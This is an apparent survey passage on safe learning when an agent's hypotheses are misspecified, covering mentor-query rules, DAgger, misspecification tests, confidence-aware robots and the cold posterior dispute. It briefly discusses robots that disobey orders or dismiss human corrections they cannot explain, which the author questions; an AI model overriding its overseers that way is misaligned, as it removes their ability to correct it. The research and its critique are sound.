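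### Asking when nothing similar has come up

A mentor can make exploration safer, as in delegative reinforcement learning, but the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, base the rule on similarity. They treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the probability of avoiding it in every round is the product of the payoffs. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, that probability is about 37%.

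They assume that knowledge transfers between similar inputs, rather than assuming a model of the environment. If the agent takes an action the mentor chose for one input and uses it for another, the result is worse than the mentor's choice for the second input by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The agent has to know how to measure this distance.

The agent also has a class of candidate policies for the mentor. It occasionally asks for help at random and uses the answers to favour the candidates that predict the mentor well. The rest of the time, it uses a favoured candidate to pick an action. It takes that action if the mentor has chosen it for a nearby input, and asks for help otherwise.

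Similarity limits how much harm each mistake can do, while the policy class limits how many mistakes there are. Suppose the trainee handles 10,000 boilers, each described by a single reading between 0 and 1, with L = 1. Without a policy class, she might copy her supervisor's action on the nearest earlier reading. To keep the total added risk below 1%, she could copy him only when that reading was within 0.000001 of the new one. There are about a million intervals of that width, so if the readings were spread out, she would have to ask him about nearly every boiler.

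Now suppose her policy class limits her to 20 unnoticed mistakes. She could take an action whenever he had chosen it for a reading within 0.0005 of the current one, which leaves only about 2,000 intervals to cover for each action. Her other queries would be random checks or would reveal a mistake by her favoured candidate, and the policy class also limits the number of those mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without a learnable policy class, any algorithm in general either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. With a learnable class, the agent's regret and its rate of asking both go to zero as the time horizon grows. The mentor's policy must therefore still be in a known class, but the agent no longer needs a true model of the environment. Cohen and colleagues' imitator also relies on an assumption about the policy instead of the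 environment. Its prior must give weight to the true policy, but it does not need a measure of distance.

If the mentor's policy isn't in the class, similarity still offers some protection. Suppose the best candidate is wrong about 1% of inputs. The trainee could then make about 100 mistakes over 10,000 boilers, but each unnoticed one would add at most 0.0005 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.05. The possible damage grows with the number of boilers, and shrinking the distance to offset this would require her to ask more often.

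All this depends on whether the distance reflects danger. Two boilers might show identical readings even though only one has a blocked flue. If the supervisor restarted the safe one, the trainee would treat the other as familiar and restart it too. More readings would help the trainee tell them apart, but with ten instead of one, the 2,000 intervals would become about 10³³ regions.

A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to environments whose states change with the agent's actions. Its algorithm's regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than the time horizon, even when some mistakes are permanent and the environment never restarts. It also relies on a learnable policy class and on transfer between similar states. The results in these two papers come closest, of those in this section, to the kind of safety guarantee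 the pessimistic agent has.

### Doing as well as an imperfect class allows

Agnostic learning compares the learner with the best member of the class, without assuming that the truth is in the class. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) applied this idea to imitation in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Simple imitation trains only on situations the demonstrator encountered, so one mistake can lead the imitator into unfamiliar situations where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in familiar situations, its expected loss over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by up to εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the excess can reach 10.

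Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the imitator act and asks the demonstrator what he would have done in each situation that arises. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains, and repeats. Because it trains on the situations its own policies create, the extra cost falls to about uεT, where ε is now the error of the best policy in the class on those situations. The factor u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u = 1, the example's extra cost drops from 10 to 0.1.

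This result doesn't need realizability, but it isn't a safety guarantee, because DAgger restarts the task many times and the imitator makes real mistakes while it learns. If a mistake can ruin the rest of an attempt, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost in the example is 10 again. Since ε is an average, it can be small even if the best policy in the class gets every gas leak wrong, provided it gets thousands of routine steps right.

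In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied misspecification when the learner can't ask the demonstrator further questions. They asked how many times as far from the demonstrator the learned policy can be as the best policy in the class, comparing whole sequences of H steps. With unlimited computing, a learner can keep this factor constant. For any method that trains by predicting one step at a time, the factor grows at least in proportion to H in the worst case. Over 1,000 steps, a class whose best policy is off by 0.0001 could therefore yield a learned policy that is off by about 0.1. They also showed that for some simple classes, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor close to constant.

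Agnostic guarantees are even harder to obtain when an agent has to learn from its own rewards. Kosoy and Pathak note that regret against the best of a finite set of policies can grow with the square root of the number of policies. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so they compare the agent with a guaranteed value instead.

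Another approach allows regret to grow in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the class. But Appel and Kosoy object that such results typically require the class to approximate the environment well in every state, whereas realistic approximations often work only in particular regions. A cautious agent's approximation may well fail in the dangerous regions, since the agent will have the least data about them.

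| Approach | What replaces realizability | What the theorems promise | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian learning (Kosoy; Appel and Kosoy; Kosoy and Pathak) | Some hypothesis in the class is true of part of the world | Average reward approaches the best guaranteed value of any true hypothesis | Protection from traps, any guarantee beyond the worst case, and usually efficient computation |
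| Asking about unfamiliar inputs (Plaut and colleagues) | Actions transfer between similar inputs, and the mentor's policy is in a learnable class | Regret and the rate of asking both go to zero, even with irreversible mistakes | Freedom from a known mentor class, and practicality when inputs have many dimensions |
| DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | Nothing about the class, but the task restarts and the demonstrator labels what the imitator encounters | Extra cost is proportional to the error of the best policy in the class | Safety during training, and protection from rare or irreversible mistakes |
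| One-step-at-a-time imitation in a wrong class (Rohatgi and colleagues) | Some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator over whole sequences | With a suitable training method, error is at most roughly H times that of the best policy | Accuracy over long sequences |

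## Can an agent notice that its hypotheses are all wrong and ask for help?

An agent can sometimes notice that its hypotheses are all wrong, if they predict badly enough and it keeps collecting data. Bayes' rule alone doesn't reveal this, because the trainee's posteriors were the same when all three of her explanations fitted a hundred times worse. But she could keep a separate record of how well her explanations predict, and call her supervisor when the record looks bad. Statisticians have tests for this, and a few robots have used similar signals in their interactions with people. However, no such test can reliably warn of a danger that leaves no trace in the data beforehand.

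### Would the model have produced these data?

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data that the fitted model would produce. A statistician generates many artificial datasets from the posterior and chooses a diagnostic, such as the number of heads or the largest reading. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the diagnostic is at least as large as in the real one. A p-value close to 0 or 1 means that the model would rarely produce data like these.

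The check is often too lenient because it uses the data twice, first to determine the posterior and then to test it. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) addresses this problem. Suppose an imitator's class contains coins of every possible bias, and its mentor chooses heads 70 times out of 100. The posterior moves to about 70%, the artificial datasets average about 70 heads, and the p-value is about one half. Almost any other number of heads would give about the same p-value, so a check with a 5% threshold would almost never fire, whereas a calibrated check would fire 5% of the time even with a correct model.

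The choice of diagnostic matters too. If the mentor strictly alternates between heads and tails, the number of heads looks normal but the number of switches doesn't. He switches 99 times in 100 choices, while a fair coin would switch about 50 times.

A holdout check fits the model to some of the data and tests it on the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that this gives calibrated p-values under standard conditions. But *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) warns that fitting the posterior to much less data may make the check worse at detecting a wrong model.

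An agent can run a holdout check each day by testing the previous day's model on the new observations, but repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. If the trainee ran a fresh check every day with a 5% threshold, she would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days, even with a perfect model. She needs a test that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm low even if she runs it after every observation indefinitely.

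### Betting against every hypothesis at once

One such test uses an outside predictor, q, which gives a probability to each next observation before it arrives. Write q(h) for the probability it has given to the whole history. The test compares this with the best that any hypothesis in the class has managed:

R(h) = q(h) / [the largest ν(h) for any ν in M]

If the truth is in the class, the probability that R(h) ever reaches 1/a is at most a.

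The proof is short. If the truth μ is in M, the largest ν(h) is at least μ(h), so R(h) is at most q(h)/μ(h). Each new observation x multiplies this ratio by q(x | h)/μ(x | h). The average of this factor under μ is the sum of q(x | h) over the observations that μ allows, which is at most 1. So the ratio starts at 1 and never grows on average. By the same betting argument that shows a true hypothesis's posterior is unlikely to fall far, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/a is at most a.

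*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) develops tests of this kind that work for any sample size and need none of the usual regularity conditions. The basic version fits the outside predictor to half the data, then compares its likelihood on the other half with the best likelihood in the class. The paper also describes a sequential version. If the best likelihood in the class is hard to compute, an upper bound can be used instead.

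The false-alarm bound doesn't involve w(μ), so the designer doesn't have to guess the prior weight on the truth. A false alarm also does little harm to a cautious agent, since it only leads to unnecessary calls to the mentor.

However, the test becomes useless when the class is too rich. A universal class includes a program that prints whatever has happened so far, which gives the history a probability of one. R(h) then can't exceed 1, so the test never fires. The designer could divide by the agent's overall prediction ξ(h) instead. Since ξ(h) is at least w(μ) · μ(h), the same proof works if the threshold rises to 1/(a · w(μ)), but the threshold then depends on the unknown prior weight again. If the outside predictor q is also in the class, the new ratio can't exceed 1/w(q), so the test can fire only if q has less than a times the prior weight of the truth.

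One reason to leave a good outside predictor out of the class is that it may only predict observations. A neural network could forecast the trainee's pressure readings very accurately without implying anything about carbon monoxide, so she couldn't use it to decide whether to restart the boiler. She could still use it to discover that all her explanations of the boiler predict poorly.

### The imitator that stops too soon

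The imitator with two wrong models of its mentor is a good case for this test. The mentor chooses heads half the time, the models say 70% and 30%, and the outside predictor is a fair coin. After n queries in which heads and tails differ by L,

ln R ≈ 0.087 · n − 0.424 · L.

With a = 0.001, the alarm sounds when ln R reaches 6.91, which can't happen before query 80 even if heads and tails are equal. But with α = 0.001, the imitator stops asking as soon as the difference reaches 9, and in about 62% of runs it has stopped by query 80. The alarm sounds before the imitator stops in only about 28% of runs. In the rest, the ratio stops changing because the imitator gets no new data about its mentor.

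Some of those runs contain no sign of trouble. If the imitator stops at query 23, it has seen 16 heads and 7 tails, almost exactly what the 70% model predicts. A posterior predictive check on the number of heads would find nothing wrong either.

A designer can make the test more likely to fire before the imitator stops asking. Raising a to 0.05 lets the test fire from query 36, when the imitator has stopped asking in only about a quarter of runs. If the designer instead keeps a at 0.001 and lowers α to 10⁻⁶, the imitator has stopped by query 80 in about 11% of runs. But the remedy that addresses the cause is to have the imitator keep asking at some minimum rate, even when it seems certain. The test has fired in more than 99% of runs after 300 queries, which an imitator asking on a random 1% of steps would reach within about 30,000 steps.

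The minimum query rate can shrink over time and still serve its purpose. An imitator that also asked with probability 1/√t at step t would collect 300 queries in about 22,500 steps. When the truth is in the class, the sum of its cubed query probabilities would still be finite, which is the property Cohen and colleagues proved. This precaution seems to require few extra queries, but an imitator with a wrong model would keep acting on it until the alarm sounded.

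The outside predictor must also suit the way the agent's hypotheses are wrong. If the mentor chose heads 90% of the time, a fair coin would predict him worse than the 70% model does, and the alarm would almost certainly never go off. A predictor that learned the share of heads would eventually trigger it. On an evenly split history, however, that predictor could trigger the alarm no earlier than query 104, compared with query 80 for the fair coin.

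### Robots that measure their own confusion

Robotics researchers have built a related signal into the model of the person. The robot assumes that people tend to choose actions with a low cost under some objective θ, and estimates how strong that tendency is:

the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−κ · the action's cost under θ)

When κ is large, the person almost always picks the best action for θ, and when κ is zero, all actions are equally likely. Most earlier methods fixed κ in advance. If the robot instead estimates κ and finds that it is low for every θ, this suggests that nothing in the hypothesis space explains what the person is doing.

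This partly solves the trainee's problem of how to update "something else", because setting κ to zero treats unexplained behaviour as random and so gives it a probability.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to keep a small drone away from a walking person. The drone assumes she is heading for a known goal. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of κ and gradually discounts old observations. When she stops behaving as expected, its predictions spread out and it gives her more room. The planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision exceeds 1%.

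Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with one that always trusted its model and one that never did:

- When the person walked straight to a known goal, all three drones were about equally safe.
- When she walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to her and took longer to reach their goals.
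- When she also walked to an unknown goal, the three were about equally safe, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

The drone has an advantage over the imitator because it can watch the person continuously without asking for anything. Its safety claim still depends on the predictions being right, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation tends to underestimate the collision risk. They rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.

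*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot only models the arm's distance from the table. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants it closer to the table. The paper's robot instead compares her push with the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount. If she pushed much harder than that, she probably meant something else, so the robot changes its objective less.

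In pushes recorded from 12 people, the estimated κ was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature being corrected. Another 12-person study compared a robot using the new method with an ordinary learner on four tasks. On the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the person wanted. On the other two there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since a robot that learns less from a confusing correction still doesn't know what the person meant.

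A longer paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), discusses what a robot should do when κ is low for every objective. In collaborative work, the robot could stop and ask for clarification. In assistive work, the paper suggests that it might dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. Dismissing the correction is the opposite of deferring, and a push that the robot can't explain may be the most important one it ever gets. This worries me less for a robot carrying cups than for one handling gas valves.

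The same paper tests the method on demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, and the robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When they tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every objective.

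Then the participants repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded from these with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. Its hypothesis space was still wrong, but the data no longer showed it. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence again, because other participants had passed close to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive, because the robot can then find wrong explanations for more inputs.

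### A robot that obeys when its test fails

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simulated robot that takes orders from an imperfect person. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and may disobey when it estimates that another action would suit her better. If its model of her preferences includes the right features, it does better than a robot that always obeys. If the model lacks some of the features she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse.

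Their test uses human orders that the robot can't explain. Suppose the robot sees three actions as low, medium and high on everything it measures. The human should order the high one if more is better and the low one if less is better. No set of weights makes the medium action the best, so if she orders it, she probably cares about something the robot doesn't measure.

The robot obeys every one of its first ten orders. It treats each as if it were the first order it had received, fits the preferences that make the order most likely, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it has the right features, it should nearly always agree with the order. If it agrees too rarely, it keeps obeying indefinitely. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, this robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did equally well when no features were missing.

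A cautious designer would want this response, because the robot gives up its independence when its model fails. But the test can miss small gaps in the model. A robot that measures only one feature can explain orders for just two of the ten actions, those with the highest and lowest values of that feature. A robot that measures nine of the ten features can explain every order, so it would pass the test however many orders it received. To this robot, the ten actions are points in nine dimensions. Ten typical points in nine dimensions are all corners of the shape they form, and for each corner, some set of weights on the features makes that action the best.

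### Learners that may say "I don't know"

In the "knows what it knows" framework, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2008, a learner must either predict correctly or say that it doesn't know, and it may say so only a limited number of times. When observations have no noise and the hypothesis class is finite, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the data, predict when they all agree, and otherwise ask. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with N hypotheses it asks at most N − 1 times.

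This can be very slow. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a class in which exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs is positive. If a boiler has 20 switches and only one combination is dangerous, a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask about 1,048,575 combinations. A learner that may make one mistake can call every combination safe until it finds the dangerous one. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) discusses a relaxed framework that allows up to k mistakes, but with the boiler, a single mistake could cause an accident.

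If the true hypothesis is not among those the learner considers, the remaining hypotheses may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner would then accept it without asking for help. It finds out for certain that all its hypotheses are wrong only if the data eliminate every one of them.

An agnostic version therefore can't guarantee that every prediction is correct. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the realizability assumption and gives regret guarantees, which permit many individual errors. For learners that can't abstain, the standard agnostic bound allows roughly √(D · T) more mistakes over T rounds than the best hypothesis makes, where D measures the complexity of the hypothesis class. With 1,024 hypotheses, D is at most 10, so the bound allows about 300 extra mistakes over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

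A stronger guarantee is possible if the designer knows that one hypothesis is always close to the truth. Suppose one of the trainee's N hypotheses estimates the risk to within 0.05 in every situation, and her supervisor can tell her the true risk when she asks. She discards any hypothesis that an answer shows to be off by more than 0.05. If the remaining estimates span at most 0.1, she uses their midpoint, which is within 0.05 of the good hypothesis and so within 0.1 of the truth. If they span more than 0.1, she asks, and the answer eliminates the highest, the lowest or both. She is never off by more than 0.1 and asks at most N − 1 times.

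This is approximate realizability in a demanding form, because the good hypothesis has to be close in every situation, including the dangerous ones.

### Alarms for neural inference

Some scientists now train neural networks to do Bayesian inference. They simulate many datasets from a model with known parameters, and the network learns to produce a posterior directly from a dataset. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for this purpose, explains that when real data differ from the simulations, the network may not even produce the misspecified model's posterior. Its output may instead reflect the training data and the network's own tendencies. Arguments about which hypotheses keep their probability under Bayes' rule don't apply to such an output.

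The usual alarm measures how far the real data lie from the simulated data. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) sets the threshold so that a chosen share of held-out simulated datasets would trigger a false alarm. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the method adjusts how it summarizes the data. In the paper's tests, the method sometimes missed small amounts of contamination, so it made no adjustment and accuracy dropped. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) combines a similar distance test with posterior predictive checks.

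Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, tried to make the networks more reliable instead of adding a warning. Their training method penalizes a network when its posteriors conflict with Bayes' rule, and it can use real data whose true parameters are unknown. In two synthetic and two real case studies, the method improved robustness when the likelihood was available, even under severe misspecification.

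*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* suggested another signal. A predictively oriented posterior can remain spread over several hypotheses when none is adequate. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) builds a practical detector on this idea. The spread isn't conclusive by itself, because it can also happen when one of the hypotheses is true.

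The same work leaves open how to find which part of a model is wrong, which a cautious agent would need to know. Suppose all the trainee's hypotheses predict the pressure gauge slightly worse than an outside predictor does, by 0.001 nats per reading. With a = 0.001, the sequential test would typically fire after about 6,900 readings, or just under five days. The alarm would be correct, but the hypotheses might be wrong only about the gauge. Every realistic model is a little wrong somewhere, so an agent that responded to any such alarm by deferring to its mentor permanently would end up never acting alone.

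### Two worlds that agree until the accident

If one of her hypotheses predicted the gauge's readings perfectly but wrongly implied that restarting the boiler is harmless, no test on those readings could reveal the error, because she never restarts the boiler.

The limit applies to every test. Suppose two environments give the same probabilities to everything before a dangerous event E. One is harmless and in the agent's class, and the other is the real environment, which is neither. Whether an alarm sounds before E can depend only on the history up to that point, so an alarm is equally likely in both. If the test's false-alarm probability is at most a whenever the true environment is in the class, then the probability of a warning before E in the real environment is also at most a. With a = 0.001, the agent gets no warning before E at least 99.9% of the time.

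Neither more data from before E nor a cleverer test helps. The pessimistic agent benefits from this limit, because nothing it observes before E can refute μ_E, the false model that keeps it from causing E. Unlike a detector, which needs evidence, the agent can act on a danger that has left none, provided that some hypothesis in its top set predicts that danger.

The argument also shows that an agent can raise the chance of an alarm in the dangerous world only by raising the chance of a needless one in the harmless world. The agents of Plaut and colleagues make this trade by design, because they ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Under that rule, the trainee would ring her supervisor before her first restart in either world, and in the harmless one she would waste his time. The rule protects her only if her measure of similarity marks dangerous situations as unfamiliar.

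Information from outside the agent's own history can distinguish the two worlds with less risk. An event that would be new to the trainee may have happened to other engineers, and their accident reports would count against the hypothesis that restarting the boiler is harmless before she touched it. Her supervisor could also tell her that restarting a boiler with a blocked flue can kill people. When a trial is reversible, someone can set up the situations that ordinary experience leaves out. In the experiment with the cup, a few demonstrations that passed close to the laptop were enough to lower the robot's misplaced confidence.

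## Do very large neural networks make the assumption nearly true?

A very large neural network can usually come close to the truth on familiar inputs, which is part of what realizability requires. The safety proofs also assume that the network's good settings have enough prior probability and that the network's likelihood describes how the data arose. Experiments since 2020 give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

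A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the data well. A Bayesian neural network treats every setting as a hypothesis and keeps a posterior over all of them.

### The case for flexible networks

Under a typical universal approximation theorem, neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. For any error the designer will tolerate, however small, some large enough network stays within that error across the whole range. If the risk from a boiler depends on its pressure and temperature in some complicated but continuous way, the designer doesn't have to guess the formula in advance.

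Real networks are flexible too. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that image-recognition networks can fit a training set even when its labels are random. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that this flexibility is desirable. They distinguish a model's support, the range of datasets to which it gives any probability, from its inductive biases, which determine how it spreads that probability. They argue that the support should include everything the designer thinks possible, even pure noise, while the inductive biases should favour the kinds of pattern found in real problems.

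Wilson and Izmailov illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts its prior directly on functions. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With random labels, it fitted every training image but classified only 10.4% of new images correctly, which is no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same model classified 54.3% of new images correctly. They also estimated how probable the training labels were under a Bayesian neural network's prior. This probability fell as they randomized more of the labels, which shows that the prior favoured real patterns even though the network could represent noise.

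This is a better argument than one from flexibility alone. It resembles the case for a universal class of programs, with the advantage that neural networks run on real computers.

### What the argument leaves out

The approximation theorems only cover functions of the inputs the network receives. If the trainee's network receives a boiler's pressure but no information about its flue, it can at best learn the average risk at each pressure. The theorems also allow the network to grow as the tolerated error shrinks, whereas a real network has a fixed size. So the theorems support only approximate realizability, and only when the network receives the right inputs.

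A good setting of the weights also needs prior probability. Suppose a network is close to the truth only when 1,000 of its weights are each within 0.01 of a particular value, and the prior on each weight is a standard normal distribution. Each weight has at most a 0.8% chance of being close enough, so the prior probability that all 1,000 are close enough is at most about 10⁻²⁰⁹⁸. As with very long programs, predictions would be only slightly worse, but the imitator's α would have to be even smaller than this probability. The probability should be higher for real networks, because many different settings compute nearly the same function, but nobody knows how much higher for something as complicated as a mentor's policy.

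The likelihood can be wrong even if the function is right. A network that can fit any curve but has a likelihood with constant noise is misspecified in the same way as the models in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression problem.

Wilson and Izmailov write that "Every model is misspecified", including flexible ones such as Bayesian neural networks. They recommend tempering for almost any model.

### The cold posterior dispute

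If flexible networks made the assumptions nearly true, the ordinary Bayesian posterior should predict about as well as any tempered version, which is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. Setting T = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and T = 0.1 in effect counts every observation ten times. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found that tempered versions with T below 1 predicted better than the ordinary posterior. Lowering T is the opposite of the earlier remedy for overconfidence, which gives each observation less weight.

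Researchers tested a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and another network that judged whether film reviews were positive. On both tasks, averaging predictions over the ordinary posterior did worse than training a single network in the usual way. Lowering the posterior's temperature T below 0.1 greatly improved the results on CIFAR-10, and even T = 0.0001 beat both the ordinary posterior and the single network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at low temperatures is called the cold posterior effect.

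Wenzel and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they generated artificial data from a small network's own prior, T = 1 worked best, as it should when the assumptions hold. Their tests also suggested that they were sampling the posterior accurately. But a network drawn at random from the usual normal prior on the weights typically put nearly all the photographs into the same few classes. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect. Deeper or wider networks needed even lower temperatures, which counts against the hope that size alone will fix misspecification.

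Other researchers proposed that the likelihood was the problem. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) attributes one such explanation, data curation, to Laurence Aitchison. People who build image datasets often keep only images that several people label the same way. If five people independently gave an image the same label, that label carries the evidence of five observations, and counting it once makes the posterior too cautious. But the paper notes that curation explains only part of the effect.

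Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped or shifted copies of the training images. An ordinary likelihood doesn't account for these copies. They sampled the posterior far more thoroughly than anyone had before, using 512 specialized processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes over CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, they found no cold posterior effect, and the ordinary posterior classified 89.6% of new photographs correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single network.

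This is good evidence that augmentation matters, but augmentation can't be the whole explanation. Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect on film reviews without augmentation, while Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 was best for the same network and task. Either of two differences might explain the disagreement: the groups used different sampling methods, and the prior used by Izmailov and colleagues had about a fortieth of the variance of the one used by Wenzel and colleagues. Noci and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own.

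The dispute has since moved away from finding a single cause. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found the effect in agents that learn to play simple video games, again without augmentation. These agents estimate the future reward of each action and learn from the differences between successive estimates. Averaged over 50 runs per setting, colder posteriors scored higher. Statistical tests showed that the differences often didn't follow the normal distribution assumed in the likelihood. The trained weights didn't fit a normal prior either, and replacing it with one that allowed more extreme weights improved performance.

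McLatchie, Fong and colleagues proved that tempering hardly changes predictions once there is enough data, but an agent starts with very little. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and methods of inference, and cites a 2022 argument that the effect depends on the network's architecture. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) cites another explanation, that the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (October 2026) still analyses tempering in simplified, linear networks.

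The cold posterior's better average predictions don't make it safe for a cautious agent to use. At T = 0.1, the earlier imitator, with α = 0.001 and the 70% and 30% models of its mentor, drops one of the models after a single choice by the mentor, because that choice moves the odds to about 4,800 to 1.

Even the thorough sampling by Izmailov and colleagues, who collected 720 samples of the CIFAR-10 posterior, would be far too coarse for a top set. A group of hypotheses with a posterior probability of 0.0001 would have only about a 7% chance of appearing among 720 independent samples, and the imitator in the travel agency used an α of 10⁻¹⁴.

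### Inputs that never varied in training

Izmailov and colleagues also tested their networks on corrupted photographs, for example with added noise or blur. This is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change after training but the correct answer for each input doesn't.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly sampled posterior | 89.6% | 70.9% |
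| Average of 50 separately trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The Bayesian network lost all of its advantage over the single network. In the worst case, severe pixelation, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on the network's predictions during training. Training therefore provides no information about those weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If a corner pixel is lit in a later image, each network in the posterior multiplies it by a random number, and the predictions get worse. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes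 the unused weights towards zero, so the single network it produces ignores the corners. The same problem arises whenever some inputs are fixed combinations of others throughout training.

Izmailov and colleagues point out that the class contains a reasonable solution, because ordinary training finds one. This failure happens because the posterior hasn't ruled out the bad settings. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average. They propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data never varied, which made the networks more robust.

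This result is less discouraging for an agent that can ask for help, because such an agent can use the disagreement among Bayesian hypotheses instead of averaging their predictions into a bad guess. If the lit corner pixel were a warning light that had never come on before, the single network would ignore it, but the Bayesian hypotheses would disagree, so the agent would call its mentor.

But the disagreement isn't a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. In the first of the two studies, Izmailov and colleagues trained a Bayesian network on CIFAR-10, then showed it photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. The network was less confident about a random house number than about a random CIFAR-10 photograph 88% of the time. A method designed to detect unfamiliar images scored 99% on the same comparison.

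### Is a close approximation enough?

For the safety proofs, a close approximation gives protection that runs out. Let G be the set of networks that always give the next observation at least e^(−ε) times its true probability, and let W be their combined prior probability. The betting argument that protects a true hypothesis then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, after any number n of observations,

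the posterior probability of G ≥ δ · W · e^(−εn).

With ε = 0.001, the last factor is about 0.37 after 1,000 observations and less than 0.00005 after 10,000. A larger network can make ε smaller, but it may also make W smaller. The actual posterior may stay well above this limit, but the proof guarantees protection for an approximate hypothesis only temporarily, whereas the guarantee for a true hypothesis is permanent.

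An agent that learns by acting has a further problem, even if the approximation is uniformly good. In the boiler example, there are 20 switches, and one of the 1,048,576 combinations is dangerous. Suppose each combination is described by a random list of 5,600 numbers, each +1 or −1. Lists this long can be chosen so that any two different lists are nearly unrelated, meaning that the average product of their corresponding entries is between −0.1 and 0.1.

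The predicted risk of a combination is the average of the entry-by-entry products of its list and the dangerous combination's list. This prediction is exactly 1 for the dangerous combination and within 0.1 of zero for every other. So whichever combination is dangerous, some linear function of the 5,600 features predicts the risk of every combination to within 0.1. But the trainee can't learn from this which combination is dangerous, so she may have to ask about nearly all of them.

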